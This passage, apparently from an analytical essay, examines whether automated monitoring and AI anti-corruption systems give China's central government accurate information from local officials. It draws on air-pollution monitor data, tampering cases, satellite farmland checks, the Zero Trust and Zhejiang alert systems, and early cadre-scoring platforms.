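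Anastasopoulos and Lian go too far when they write that no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic. If the system wrongly flagged only one innocent person in 100,000, there would be about 10 false alarms alongside the 10 real ones. A second check, also 99 percent accurate, would cut 10,000 false alarms to 100, and a third would cut them to one. But this works only if the checks make unrelated mistakes, and two programs that read the same phone records will tend to flag the same harmless people. The authorities also have no good way to measure how accurately a system detects plotters, because they know of so few.

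### The same arithmetic for officials

Corrupt officials are much more common than plotters. Suppose, for illustration, that 5 percent of 1,000,000 officials have committed an offense. That makes 50,000 offenders and 950,000 innocent officials. The table compares this case with a search for 10 disloyal officials among the same million.

| Target of the search | Accuracy | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
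|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 disloyal officials | 99% | about 10 | about 10,000 | 0.1% |
| 50,000 offenders | 99% | 49,500 | 9,500 | 84% |
| 50,000 offenders | 90% | 45,000 | 95,000 | 32% |

If 5 percent of officials take part in graft, most alerts from a system that is 99 percent accurate are right. At 90 percent accuracy, two out of three alerts are wrong, but an inspector who follows them up is still right over six times as often as one who picks officials at random. The objection is therefore much weaker for common graft than for rare disloyalty. The true rate of offending is unknown, but the share of alerts that investigators confirm matters more in practice, and it has been measured in Zhejiang.

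The harm from false alarms also depends on how the government responds to them. Rechecking the accounts after 95,000 mistaken alerts would be a nuisance, but detaining officials over them could terrify the whole civil service and make it less honest.

The earlier model of lying shows why. An official who admits a shortfall pays T, and a liar pays F with probability p. Now let q be the chance that the system wrongly flags an honest official, who then also pays F. Honesty costs T + q × F, so the official lies when

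p × F < T + q × F, or equivalently (p − q) × F < T.

Deterrence depends on the gap between p and q. If T stays at 10 and F at 50, and a strict cutoff gives p = 0.3 and q = 0.05, then (0.3 − 0.05) × 50 = 12.5, which is more than 10, so the official stays honest. Lowering the cutoff might raise p to 0.5 but q to 0.35. Then (0.5 − 0.35) × 50 = 7.5, which is less than 10, so the official lies, even though the system now catches more liars.

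### More measurement, same incentives

Another objection concerns officials' incentives more than accuracy. Lin and Wang, in *Urban management in authoritarian China*, studied Hangzhou's "city brain", the system whose cameras Weber described, and doubt that it will change how officials behave. A cadre's superiors judge political performance mainly by the ability to keep order. As long as cadres know this, Lin and Wang argue, they will put stability ahead of their other work, however much the city measures. They cite research finding that local police sometimes neglect criminal investigations for the same reason.

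The city brain has also made data uploads a new target for officials. Hangzhou counts how much data each of its 101 departments and localities uploads and includes the figure in cadres' annual appraisals. The mayor severely criticizes the head of any unit that uploads too little, which hurts that person's chances of promotion. This discourages offices from hoarding data, but it rewards quantity, and an official can upload a great deal without including anything embarrassing.

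Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once rewards and punishments depend on it. The British economist Charles Goodhart formulated the law in 1975 in the context of monetary policy, writing that a statistical regularity collapses once a government relies on it for control. Anastasopoulos and Lian apply the law to citizens who learn which words and movements attract attention. They make a similar point about local officials, who have reason to suppress alerts when leaders demand stability and may inflate threats when leaders demand vigilance.

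Officials can also use a monitoring tool for their own purposes. During the pandemic, a color-coded "health code" on people's phones determined whether they could travel. In 2022, local officials in Henan province reportedly turned the codes red for people who had lost access to their deposits in several rural banks, to keep them from traveling to a protest.

Lin and Wang base their argument on official documents and 13 interviews, ten of them with grassroots cadres. Many interviewees were reluctant to discuss stability and social control. Lin and Wang did not compare officials' behavior before and after the city brain arrived. The central government could also avoid the problem they describe, since a government that can measure more things can reward officials for different ones. The argument's strength is that it applies even to a perfectly accurate city brain, because the officials using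 it would still have careers that depend on keeping the streets quiet.

### Would a ruler believe the software?

AI fed with bad data would leave a ruler worse off only if the ruler trusted it more than the old reports. Tan Zhenlin made some allowance for exaggeration when he estimated the 1958 harvest, but a ruler might make none for a figure that comes from a computer. Anastasopoulos and Lian warn that automation can make worthless output look like hard data and tempt leaders to "mistake measurement for knowledge".

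Rulers might not be so credulous. The ruler in the model by Gehlbach and colleagues already discounts applause from frightened people, and such a ruler would discount the software too. Anastasopoulos and Lian also cite experiments in which people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes became less willing to rely on it. They expect this to embolden citizens, but it should also apply to leaders if someone shows them the mistakes. Xi seems to have heard about some of them. After the trouble with the poverty statistics, he questioned whether "uniform quantitative targets" were the right approach.

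Nobody in this debate has measured what rulers believe before and after they adopt such systems. Experiments give some support to the claim that AI can misinform a ruler, at least for censorship, but the claim that it makes rulers more confident is still conjecture.

### What sensors can escape

The data problem mostly concerns what people say and write, so sensor data avoid part of it. Repression does not change a rain gauge's readings or reduce their number. Margaret Roberts, who helped to identify the authoritarian data problem, told Truex that machines might reduce the principal-agent problem in surveillance, because a government would rely less on people whose incentives differ from its own.

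Sensors help only with things that leave a physical trace, and someone still has to act on the readings. Zhengzhou had used smart-city technology for years when torrential rain struck in July 2021. Its monitoring and flood-control systems performed poorly, and many people were killed or injured. Lin and Wang partly blame a divided bureaucracy that hampered the flow of information between departments.

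Goodhart's law also applies to instrument readings. Once an air-quality reading affects promotions, an official who cannot edit it still has a reason to change the air around the monitor.

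## Do automatic measurements give the center true numbers?

The best evidence on whether technology can give a ruler accurate information despite dishonest subordinates comes from China's air pollution monitors. During the 2010s, the central government stopped relying on figures that city officials could edit and began collecting readings directly from the instruments. The monitors were automated but did not use AI. Still, the reform removed people from the path between an event and the ruler, as optimists hope AI will do, and economists could compare the numbers from before and after.

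### The 35 percent jump

City leaders had good reason to hide pollution. Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026), in *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, explain that since 2005 superiors have judged them on environmental targets as well as economic growth. Closing a dirty factory helps meet the environmental targets but hurts growth, whereas reporting cleaner air than the city really had could help meet them without slowing growth. Until about 2012 cities also counted their own "blue sky days", on which an index of air pollution stayed within a limit. Lin Yang (2026), who discussed *Strategic Capture of Monitors* at a conference, cites earlier research that found readings bunched at that limit, as one would expect if officials lowered the figures on days that narrowly missed it.

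After declaring a "war on pollution" in 2013, the government set up about 1,500 automated monitoring stations across 367 cities. Cities switched to them on different days, and Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022) used those dates in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* to measure how much the old figures had understated PM10, airborne particles up to 10 micrometers across.

Their method, called regression discontinuity, compares readings from just before and just after a cutoff, in this case the day a city automated its monitoring. Traffic and factory output rarely change much overnight, and economists can adjust for the weather. If the reported figure jumps that day, the likely explanation is a change in the reporting rather than in the air. A single jump could still be a coincidence, such as a dust storm arriving that morning, so Greenstone and colleagues ran 654 of these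 comparisons, one for each station in 123 cities.

Reported PM10 rose by 35 percent as soon as automatic monitoring began, and it stayed up. If the automatic readings were accurate, the earlier reports had shown only 1 / 1.35, or about 74 percent, of the real pollution.

Cheating was widespread. According to the American Economic Association's summary of the study, *Automating air pollution monitoring* (2022), reported pollution rose by an estimated average of 28.2 micrograms per cubic meter after automation, roughly 30 percent of the average level after the change. The estimates showed an increase in more than 70 percent of cities, and it was statistically significant in 33 of them. A city without a significant increase may still have cheated, because each city has only a few stations and their readings are noisy.

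Garnache, Ghosh and Gibney (2024), in *Replication*, reran the analysis and got the same results, which also held when they measured the weather in other ways. They also checked satellite data on how much sunlight particles in the air block. These showed no jump on the day of automation in the full sample and a negligible one in one subsample, so the air had not suddenly become dirtier. The satellite data can't rule out that the new instruments read higher than the old ones, but then reported pollution should have jumped almost everywhere, and in a sizable minority of cities it didn't.

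The false figures had misled residents as well as Beijing. After automation, online searches for face masks rose by 200 percent and searches for air filters by 28 percent. Greenstone and colleagues treat such searches as a strong predictor of purchases and conclude that people had not been protecting themselves enough.

### Cotton, water and fans

Automation stopped officials from editing the readings, but at first the cities' own environmental bureaus still ran the stations. Some bureaus began to tamper with the air the stations sampled.

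In February 2016 an air monitoring station in Xi'an moved to the roof of a university building. A defendant named Li used the move to get the station's key and memorize the password to its monitors, according to the court case published by InforMEA, a United Nations portal on environmental law. From March to June, Li and a colleague repeatedly stuffed cotton yarn into the samplers. Another defendant knew about it and asked only that the pollution index come down. Local officials had an app that showed their district's ranking in real time, as Fisman and colleagues note, and they sometimes took the cotton out when the readings fell suspiciously low. The sudden improvement still aroused suspicion, the South China Morning Post reported.

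*Air quality data faked; officials punished* (Hou, 2018) reports that officials in seven other cities manipulated nine stations in a single winter by spraying them with water. In Changde, seven people entered a station and two of them sprayed the equipment. In Shizuishan, workers ran a mist cannon for four days in December near the station, which stood on top of the environmental protection bureau. The water ran down the building and froze, and China Daily reported that pictures of the ice-covered offices spread online.

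Engineers estimate that mist cannons cut PM10 by 20 percent and finer particles by 5 percent, according to Sixth Tone. The PM10 reduction is close to the quarter that cities had been hiding before. The reading is accurate for the air at the monitor's intake, which is cleaner. But a truck spraying water beside a monitor is much easier to notice than an altered spreadsheet.

The worst case Lin Yang describes was in the city of Linfen, where in 2018 people blocked the inlets, sprayed the sensors, blew air at them with fans and restarted the equipment at night. This lowered the readings by 30 to 50 percent. The authorities detained 16 people, and a court sentenced the former director, Zhang Wenqing, to two years in prison. Some of the 16 worked for the private company that was supposed to keep local officials away from the equipment.

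### Hiring the company that runs the monitor

That company was there because Beijing had already tried to solve the problem. In 2016 it transferred the stations from the cities to six private firms, chosen by national tender. The environment ministry paid the firms, and each one covered cities scattered across several provinces, which made cozy relationships with local officials less likely.

City governments buy monitoring services of their own, for instance for industrial zones, and they could legally buy them from the firm that ran their national stations. Fisman and colleagues found that after the reform, the chance that a city had a contract with that firm in a given quarter rose by 16.6 percentage points relative to the other five firms, a large increase given the base rate of 12.5 percent. The effect came from cities whose party secretary was 57 or younger at the time of the 2018 national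 congress, and so still had a realistic chance of promotion, and it disappeared in cities with older secretaries.

After a city signed such a contract, its reported pollution fell by 3.3 to 5 percent, depending on the measure. Satellite estimates for the area around the same stations showed no significant change. Local regulators also became less likely to penalize factories within 15 kilometers of a station for air pollution, compared with factories farther away. Fisman and colleagues conclude that cities were in effect buying better readings and then enforcing the rules less near the stations, where weaker enforcement would otherwise have shown up in the readings.

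Lin Yang finds the contracts more believable than the collusion. A city might hire the firm already working there because it is convenient and cheaper. The contracts were small, and a firm caught cheating could lose its much more valuable work for the center. The satellite comparison also has a weakness, because it averages over a radius of 10 kilometers. If a city moved polluters from next to the station to the edge of that circle, the station would show an improvement that the satellite would not. The station's reading would be accurate, even though pollution across the area had not fallen.

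Either way, the station no longer represents its city. Among the more polluted cities, those that signed such contracts ended up with about 0.56 micrograms per cubic meter more fine-particle pollution than if they had improved as much as the others. An earlier study by Axbard and Deng estimated the whole benefit of real-time monitoring at 0.42 to 0.86 micrograms. On those figures, the contracts could have cancelled between 65 and 130 percent of that benefit.

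The numbers reaching Beijing still seem to be much better than they were. Automation exposed a distortion of about a quarter, and the contracts brought back a distortion of 3 to 5 percent in the cities that signed them. The comparison is rough, because the two figures come from different years and samples and the smaller one leaves out any cheating done without a contract. But it supports Lin Yang's milder reading of the reform. A local bureau could once change a figure for free, and now it has to hire a firm willing to take the risk.

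### When a person carries the sample

Many environmental measurements still depend on someone taking samples on site. Most of the fraud that Chinese authorities have publicized recently involves this manual sampling, mainly by private testing companies working for businesses. Southern Metropolis Daily's *Performative Sampling and Fabricated Data?* (2026) describes a company in Shanxi province that was supposed to test groundwater from wells in seven villages. Its staff acted out the sampling at each well, then filled the bottles with villagers' drinking water. The company reported that everything met the standard. In Jiangxi, a sampler replaced the noise of a building site with white noise recorded in an office.

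Inspectors had tried to prevent this by requiring photographs and check-ins at the site. Yi Qijiang (2026), in the National Business Daily commentary *"Environmental Sentries" Turn Accomplices to Pollution*, writes that companies now check each photograph to make sure the staged sampling looks right. One soil sampler posed with the required non-metal knife but dug with metal tools that could contaminate the sample. Yi says that cheating has moved from altering instrument data to faking the sample itself.

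Between October 2022 and December 2024 the authorities punished 1,968 testing companies for fraud and referred 167 cases for prosecution. In September 2025 a court in Chongqing sentenced three people whose company had issued 167 false reports, but suspended their seven-month prison terms. A year later the environment minister, Huang Runqiu, still called the problem serious and announced another campaign, according to Xinhua's *China steps up crackdown on fraudulent practices in environmental monitoring* (2026).

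Officials also face new rules under the State Council's regulation on environmental monitoring, in force since January 2026. It forbids them to falsify public monitoring data, hint that someone else should, or retaliate against people who refuse. The ban on hinting is sensible, since one of the Xi'an defendants only had to ask for a lower index. Officials who break these rules face disciplinary sanctions and public naming, while a testing company can be fined up to 2 million yuan and its staff banned from the industry for life. Few cases against officials were publicized in 2025 and 2026, which might mean that they tamper less with air stations than they did in 2018. It could equally mean that they hide it better or that the campaign is focused elsewhere.

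### Green paint and farmland

Satellite and aerial images don't depend on local samplers or contractors, but they can mislead too. Local governments in Yunnan and Shaanxi provinces had greening targets to meet, and trees take years to grow, so they sprayed bare cliffs green. Science Norway's *High Skies and Far-Away Emperors*, an opinion article, explains that aerial photography could not easily detect the fraud and that the officials knew this. Villagers and journalists exposed it. Sharper images might catch the same trick today, and image-recognition software could search far more hillsides than human analysts can. Beijing also uses other evidence. When central inspectors investigated the destruction of a forest near Dunhuang, they combined satellite and drone pictures with site visits, documents and meetings.

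A harder problem is that superiors can draw the wrong conclusion from an accurate image. Local governments in China must keep enough farmland to stay above a national "red line", and their farmland is monitored by satellite. Sometimes a plot becomes unsuitable for farming and officials set aside an equivalent plot elsewhere. The satellite image correctly shows that nobody is farming the original plot, but a superior who looks only at the image may order the county to restore it, at great expense and for no benefit.

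Junkai Chen (2025), in *Digital Centralization and Autocracy*, simulated this situation in an experiment with more than 2,000 Chinese officials. Some played the superior and chose among three orders, from lenient to strict. Chen told a randomly chosen part of this group about the satellite system and showed them its images. The others played the subordinate, and all learned about the local difficulties. They could deceive the superior, report the real situation, or carry out the order regardless. Some also learned that the superior was using satellite data. Whenever subordinates reported the truth, they received a simulated rejection, and Chen counted how many it took before they gave up.

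Superiors with satellite data gave stricter orders. Chen attributes this partly to the authority of a state system and partly to the data themselves, which led superiors to overestimate how much more they knew than their subordinates. Subordinates who knew about the satellite were at first more diligent in reporting the truth. Once they realized that their appeals had no effect, they increasingly turned to deception rather than obeying. Ordinary citizens in the same roles did not behave significantly differently, so the results probably don't reflect the kind of person who becomes an official.

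The optimists would predict the initial honesty, since lying to someone with satellite data is risky. The later deception also fits the earlier model of lying, because an official whose truthful explanation is rejected receives the full penalty for failure anyway. The strict orders are some of the only experimental evidence for the pessimists' claim that better data make superiors overconfident.

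But this evidence is weak. Chen registered the study in January 2025, six months after the fieldwork, so registration could not prevent selection of the most striking results. The registry entry gives the direction of the effects but not their size. Nobody in the experiment could lose a job for lying or wasting public money, and the simulated superior never listened, whereas some real superiors do.

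### Which duties an instrument can check

These cases suggest that a ruler can trust an automatic number only when the thing that matters is physical, the instrument measures it directly, and the center controls both the instrument and its immediate surroundings. Air monitoring came close to meeting these conditions once the readings went straight to Beijing, and most of the later cheating exploited the center's lack of control over the station. The groundwater tests failed because a person handled the samples between the well and the laboratory. A sensor in the well would help if someone protected it. The painted cliffs passed because Beijing wanted trees but the photographs measured only color.

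Money and better engineering can fix many such failures, but they are less useful for finding out why a number changed. A city's air may improve because the mayor closed a steel mill, because the wind shifted, or because demand for steel collapsed. Greenstone and colleagues could separate false reporting from weather on average, across hundreds of stations, but only 33 cities individually had a significant increase. A ruler deciding whether to promote a mayor needs an answer about that mayor's city. Software that detects anomalies could flag suspicious readings for inspectors, although the officials in Xi'an who removed the cotton when the numbers looked too good were already trying to avoid detection.

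Much of an official's work also can't be measured as a physical quantity. Whether a plot is worth farming depends on its soil, the cost of restoring it and what else the county would do with the money. Choosing which industry to support takes similar judgment. Luo, Wang and Yang (2025), in *Laboratories of Autocracy*, find that industrial policies imposed from above in China tend to fit local conditions poorly and do less for industrial growth. When local officials set policy, competition among them distorts which policies spread, but Luo and colleagues estimate that the economic losses from centralizing policymaking have significantly exceeded the gains.

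A center that can measure air accurately may therefore be tempted to take over decisions about matters it cannot measure as well. It still needs local officials to explain what is happening in those areas, and Chen's experiment suggests that they will stop explaining if their superiors always prefer the image.

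## Do officials let anti-corruption systems work?

Inspectors can't measure corruption with sensors, as they can air pollution, so they depend on records kept by offices that often employ the people under suspicion. Those people can withhold the data, hand it over late, or try to get the software switched off.

### Zero Trust

The best-known story of such resistance is about a system its researchers nicknamed Zero Trust. Stephen Chen reported in *Is China's corruption-busting AI system 'Zero Trust' being turned off* (2019) that the Chinese Academy of Sciences had developed it with the party's internal control bodies. It could cross-check more than 150 protected government databases to find events such as a jump in an official's savings or a bid for a government contract in the name of a relative or friend. It then estimated the chance that the event was corrupt and alerted the authorities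 if the estimate passed a set level.

The trial covered only 30 counties and cities, about 1 percent of the country, in fairly poor regions far from the centers of power. One researcher said it was limited this way to "avoid triggering large-scale resistance among bureaucrats". Since 2012 the system had caught 8,721 government employees in embezzlement, nepotism and other misconduct. Some went to prison, but most kept their jobs after a warning or minor punishment.

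Even so, several local governments in Hunan province, including those of Mayang county and the city of Huaihua, had switched it off. A discipline official in Xiushui county, Jiangxi, told Chen that nobody in government wanted to provide the data, although they usually complied "with a bit of pressure". Some officials there also objected that no law authorized a machine to read sensitive databases.

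All of this comes from one newspaper report. Chen's only named source on the system, a discipline official in Ningxiang, Hunan, confirmed that his agency still used it and was under "enormous pressure". The researchers were anonymous, and one of them could only guess that the governments that dropped the system "may not feel quite comfortable" with it. Those governments did not comment. They might have dropped it because it was expensive or unreliable, and a researcher admitted that it was bad at showing why it had flagged someone.

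The count of 8,721 also looks high. By Chen's figures, the anti-corruption campaign had disciplined more than 1.4 million people nationwide, so an average 1 percent of the country would account for about 14,000. Zero Trust alone would have caught well over half that number, in places that were probably smaller than average. The total may include people who got only an informal warning, or whose cases involved the software only in a minor way.

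### How Zhejiang turns old cases into alerts

The system in Zhejiang, a rich coastal province, is far larger, and the party has published figures for it. *Using AI to Catch Corrupt Officials*, by the commentator Ma Jiangbo (2026), collects them from the discipline inspection newspaper. Zhejiang launched the system in 2021 to monitor grassroots officials and extended it to 40 fields from 2022, under CCDI guidance.

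Zhejiang province has connected 153 government systems and gathered 6.4 billion records of how officials used their powers. Inspectors also study old cases to work out how each fraud was done, and the province has turned more than 1,000 typical cases into over 300 rules. More than 2,900 "models" run on the records. A model here is usually a set of checks that people wrote for one kind of misconduct, rather than an AI that learned from data.

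When the records match a suspicious pattern, the system issues an alert and a person checks the facts. If the facts point to misconduct, the alert becomes a lead, which inspectors follow up as they would a tip from the public. They open a case if the lead holds up.

In Ningbo, a large city in Zhejiang, a village official collected a government subsidy for serving in the post while also claiming more than 50,000 yuan in unemployment benefit. The village kept one record and the labor department the other, and each payment looked proper by itself. Matching names across the two lists was enough to reveal the overlap. The official repaid the money and was punished. Ningbo has also moved 20,000 home-care visits a day and uniform purchases for more than 700 schools onto systems it can check this way. From January to September 2026, it confirmed and dealt with 2,506 alerts in these kinds of services.

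By August 2025, Zhejiang's system had produced 198,000 "red" alerts. Investigators had confirmed 73 percent of them and obtained 59,000 leads, and the province had recovered 1.41 billion yuan.

### What the 73 percent leaves out

A 73 percent confirmation rate suggests that false positives have not overwhelmed the inspectors, which fits the earlier arithmetic for common offenses. But nobody confirmed the other 53,000 or so alerts, and the figures don't show what happened to the officials involved.

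Confirmed alerts are not necessarily cases of corruption, either. Investigators confirmed about 145,000, but only 59,000 alerts became leads, so at least 85,000 confirmed alerts did not. Many may have been clerical errors or overpayments that an office could correct. The money recovered averages about 24,000 yuan (roughly 3,500 US dollars) per lead, and the typical sum is smaller if a few large cases account for much of the total.

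Inspectors can also raise the confirmation rate by writing rules that flag only obvious cases. In Jingmen, a city in Hubei, 43 models flagged more than 3,900 entries and produced 85 leads, according to an essay by Lü Jingsheng that Cowhig (2026) translated. That is a rate of about 2 percent, compared with 30 percent in Zhejiang. Jingmen's rules may be worse, or they may be designed to catch subtler fraud.

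The biggest omission from the published figures is graft that never triggers an alert. Zhejiang could estimate it by investigating a random sample of officials whom the system had not flagged, but the figures include nothing like that. Local governments sometimes cite the number of complaints instead. Wu and Dong (2026), in Zhejiang Daily, describe Shangyu, a district that invests more than 10 billion yuan a year in public construction and receives fewer than ten complaints a year about misconduct in it. The monitoring there may be working well, but rigged tenders could also go unreported, because the winning company has no reason to complain and the losers may not know the tender was rigged.

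The totals also leave out the ranks of the people flagged and which officials, if any, are exempt from checks. The software can compare only the records it has, so officials whose family finances are never added to the data are exempt in practice.

Detection deters theft only if the penalty is large enough. If officials who are caught only have to return the money, stealing is profitable on average whenever the chance of being caught is below 100 percent. Zero Trust's many warnings may therefore have deterred little theft, even if the system found as many offenders as Chen reported.

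### Feng Jiang and the lighting contract

Feng Jiang's case shows what software contributes to an investigation and what people still have to do. Feng headed the construction finance section of a state asset office in Jiangshan, a small city in Zhejiang. Software rescanning old tender data there found the lighting contract, which had a suspiciously high technical score.

Investigators traced the score to the expert panel that judged the bids. They found that someone had influenced the panel and that 500,000 yuan had been paid. Reuters, citing state television, reported that Feng had taken bribes from bidders and acted as a middleman to pay off panel members. Investigators then found a 2020 project, described in ifeng's *AI Catches Corrupt Officials by Finding Flaws in Old Accounts* (2026), in which Feng set the specifications to match one company's product and received more than 200,000 yuan.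 In November 2025 a court sentenced him to two and a half years in prison.

People found the bribes, but the one odd score the software supplied was still valuable. Wang Conghu, a procurement scholar at Renmin University, told ifeng that regulators used to rely largely on complaints. After receiving one, they had to search through paper bids that sometimes arrived by the truckload, and finding the documents for a single project could take a week.

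Wang Conghu also described how bribery has adapted. A company may pay an official three or five years after winning a contract, or give shares to a relative. The former chairman of a state company in Liuzhou had a businessman hold his bribes until he retired, though investigators caught him. Software that compares scores can flag a rigged tender before any money moves, but it needs data on families and shareholdings to connect the official to the winning company.

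Honest officials have become more careful too. According to Wang Conghu, some who run tenders now worry about even normal meetings with companies. This caution probably prevents some bribes, but it also makes it harder for them to learn about what they are buying.

### Repairs that nobody carried out

In Wuhan, the money came from a fund for repairing residential buildings. Over five years, one construction company won 116 repair projects at housing compounds, worth 66.1 million yuan. It had only a few employees and no building crew, and many of the projects had left no trace of work.

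According to Ma Jiangbo, the city's system combined the repair accounts with lists of workers, officials' personnel records and computer logs, then used a few rules to detect the mismatch. Investigators found bid-rigging and improper approvals, and within a month they had opened cases against nine public employees.

Between August and the start of November 2026, Wuhan's model produced 260 alerts and 65 leads. In that time, inspectors opened cases against 107 people and punished 57 of them. One lead can implicate several people, because a fake repair involves both the company that invoices for it and the officials who approve it.

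### How much of this is AI?

Most of this is rule-matching, though Chinese headlines call all of it "AI anti-corruption". Ma Jiangbo writes that the systems still rely mainly on human-written rules and use language models mostly to help with guidance and paperwork.

A case from Wugang, in Hunan, shows that a good rule can work with little AI. Construction projects worth 4 million yuan or more must go to public tender. A state company had divided the work on one road into a southern side lane for about 3.25 million yuan and a northern one for about 2.77 million, over 6 million in total. The software flagged an anomaly, and further checks showed that the two projects had the same client, location and source of funds, and started at almost the same time. Inspectors opened cases against three people, including the company's chairman and general manager.

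An inspector can see exactly why such a rule produced an alert, which was not possible with Zero Trust. Simple rules also don't invent plausible falsehoods, as language models sometimes do. But they find only the kinds of fraud that someone has thought to describe. An official who invents a new kind is fairly safe until inspectors uncover a case some other way.

Even when inspectors use a language model, they may not need it. *AI-Powered Anti-Corruption Drive* (Kam, 2025) describes inspectors in Suihua, in northeast China, who used DeepSeek to analyze old-age subsidies and found payments to three dead people. Comparing the subsidy records with the death register could have found the same payments.

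The public tender center in Hefei, the capital of Anhui province, worked with the company iFLYTEK to develop a language model that reads whole bids for signs that supposed competitors wrote them together. Colluding companies could easily evade the older, simpler checks, which looked for bids sent from the same computer or internet address. In two bids for a sewer project, the model found 456 matching passages, 101 identical images and 44 shared typing errors, according to Xinhua's *Across China* (2026). Its alerts have helped the authorities solve 324 cases of collusion.

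Those are cases of companies colluding, and the total does not show how many officials were involved. Xinhua also reports that experts reviewed 657 projects the model had monitored and unanimously accepted its findings in 91 percent of them. That is a weak test of accuracy if the experts saw the findings before forming their own view, as the panel did in the model's first live evaluation. Colluding bidders can presumably use a language model to reword their bids and remove the shared errors.

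### Beijing's ambitions and its caution

The central government wants wider use of these systems. In January 2026 the CCDI's fifth plenum called for faster construction of the digital discipline inspection system, while stressing lawful and regulated use of technology, China Daily reported. In February the National Development and Reform Commission, the main planning agency, and seven other bodies issued guidelines on AI in public bidding. The agencies want AI to check tender documents, supervise the experts who judge bids and "dig for clues to suspected bid-rigging", with "human-like" reasoning. Some provinces and cities are supposed to have the main uses running by the end of 2026, and the rest of the country a year later.

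The guidelines treat the output as "a reference" for the authorities that enforce the rules. The CCDI is more guarded about its own work. Ma Jiangbo reports that in June 2026 it said it would build language models for discipline inspection in a "steady and cautious" way. Two months later, the communiqué of the CCDI's sixth plenum did not mention AI or data systems, though the Central Committee's October decision did.

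Ma Jiangbo explains the caution as a matter of responsibility, since by law only an identifiable body can open a case or punish someone. Another good reason for caution is the risk that local governments would rush to copy the technology and treat alerts as quotas to fill. But caution also lets inspectors keep control over which alerts become leads.

Some proposals are gentler. A commentary in Legal Daily, *AI Helps Deliver Targeted Integrity Education* (2026), suggests profiling cadres so that each one can be sent suitable warnings before public holidays, when gift-giving is common. It also recommends an AI counseling app where cadres can discuss their troubles anonymously, though they would have to trust that promise of anonymity in a system designed to connect every database.

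### Getting departments to share

Fengjie, a county in Chongqing, has tried twice to build a monitoring system. In 2021 it launched a platform to check village finances and welfare payments in 392 villages and neighborhoods. The platform found nearly 10,000 anomalies, but the departments that held the payment data often failed to share it or updated it late. The county's head of discipline inspection told Chongqing Daily (2024) that these data problems were the biggest difficulty.

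The second attempt, in 2023, had stronger backing because it was part of a CCDI pilot and Chongqing was connecting government databases across the municipality. Inspectors called the departments to several meetings and told them to open their databases and stop treating data as their "private plot". According to the newspaper, this solved the problem. The newspaper's main source is the official who ran the project, but the account is plausible because Fengjie's inspectors could cite orders from above, whereas Zero Trust's users had to press reluctant colleagues for data.

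### Who watches the operators?

The people who run these systems can sell data, warn a friend or ignore an alert. The party investigates its own inspectors. The CCDI reported in August 2026 that discipline bodies had received more than 15,500 complaints and leads about their own staff in the first half of the year. The bodies opened cases against 1,685 staff and punished 1,535, including 59 at the level of a provincial department or city leader. The CCDI did not report how many of those punished had misused a monitoring system.

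Officials who manage government data have also been investigated for corruption. Guizhou, a poor southwestern province, staked much of its growth on big data and attracted data centers from Apple and Huawei. Ma Ningyu, the first director of its Big Data Development Administration and later mayor of the provincial capital, came under investigation in August 2024. His successor, Jing Yaping, came under investigation in February 2025, four months after retiring, according to Caixin Global's *Former Provincial Big Data Official Investigated for Corruption* (2025). Inspectors then began investigating Li Gang, the agency's former chief engineer, as Meredith Chen reported in *China's corruption busters eye key tech sectors*.

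The authorities accused them only of "serious violations of discipline and law", the usual euphemism for corruption. They may have abused their access to data or taken bribes for contracts, as officials do in many booming industries. Caixin lists illegal fees for access to government data among the abuses in China's data industry, but it does not link these to Ma Ningyu or Jing. The Guizhou cases show that officials who control data can still be investigated. Neither Caixin nor Meredith Chen reports that a monitoring system exposed them.

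### Small offenders and powerful ones

Local resistance seems to have weakened since 2019. Zero Trust was confined to 30 counties and cities, some of which reportedly abandoned it. Zhejiang's system covers a whole province, and the bidding guidelines are meant to apply nationwide. Zhejiang could hardly have connected 153 government systems to its own if officials could still withhold their records at will.

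However, these systems mostly catch minor figures. Nanning has built 21 models, and the discipline inspection newspaper describes several of their successes. One compared school canteen accounts with staff lists and attendance records, and led to cases against ten school managers over the misuse of meal money. Another looked for sudden rises in a hospital's use of drugs and matched them to its director's years in charge. Inspectors then detained three township hospital directors.

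Even an impartial system would catch mostly junior officials, because there are far more hospital directors than governors. Junior officials' frauds also tend to be repetitive, which makes them easier to detect with fixed rules. These cases matter to the public because the money was meant for patients and schoolchildren.

Investigators also use data analysis in cases against senior people, but it seems to play a different role there. A court sentenced Li Yong, the former general manager of the state oil company CNOOC, to 14 years. He had kept more than 83 percent of his illicit gains abroad through associates, and investigators compared decades of his work records with business relationships to identify the people involved. China Daily presents this comparison as a breakthrough in investigating him and does not mention an automatic alert that made him a suspect. ifeng also lists Yao Qian,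 once head of technology supervision at the securities regulator, who accepted 2,000 units of the cryptocurrency ether, but does not explain how investigators first came to suspect him.

This evidence suggests that software helps the party choose which village officials and hospital directors to investigate, while at higher ranks it helps build a case against someone the party has already decided to investigate. Superiors have overcome much of the resistance from lower-ranking officials, and they still decide whose records are checked. People who control the data can be caught, as in Guizhou, but apparently through ordinary investigations.

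The evidence could be misleading, because the party chooses which cases to publicize and might not disclose an alert that embarrassed a senior leader. A better test would be what happens when a local system flags the party secretary of the city or county that runs it. Local inspectors answer to the party committee which that secretary leads, as well as to the inspectors above them. An alert about the secretary would cause trouble for the committee, unlike an alert about a villager's unemployment benefit. None of the cases above began with a local system flagging its own party secretary.

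## Can AI measure officials' loyalty and effort?

Disloyalty and low effort are harder to detect than theft. A stolen subsidy leaves a payment in somebody's account, but an official who privately despises the leadership or does little work may leave no record. Software has to infer loyalty and effort from visible behavior, such as attending meetings, and officials usually know which behavior counts. Several Chinese local governments have nonetheless tried to score loyalty and effort.

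### Smart Red Cloud

Sixth Tone's *‘Smart Red Cloud’ Tracks Party Cadres’ Ideological Correctness* (2017) describes an early attempt in Sichuan province, where the provincial party school was developing a platform with a startup, Yunshu Weilai. The platform would score cadres on ideological correctness and job performance, using their education, working ability, attendance at party events and comments on social media. It also took in marital status and home ownership. One function, "Portrait of Cadres", would use past evaluations to predict a cadre's future ideas and behavior.

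Liang Lihua, the company's marketing head, said leaders normally choose cadres in group discussions, mainly by studying résumés, and lack accurate data. The criticism of résumés is fair, but attendance records and marriage certificates are hardly better evidence of what someone believes. The party also has few confirmed cases of disloyalty to test the predictions against.

Sixth Tone reported that more than 50 party organizations, including the Communist Youth League and the Ministry of Education, had adopted the platform. The article relies mostly on Liang and a state newspaper, and it appeared before the scoring in Sichuan began. It is unclear what became of the platform, or whether anyone checked its predictions.

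### Scoring party committees in Chongqing

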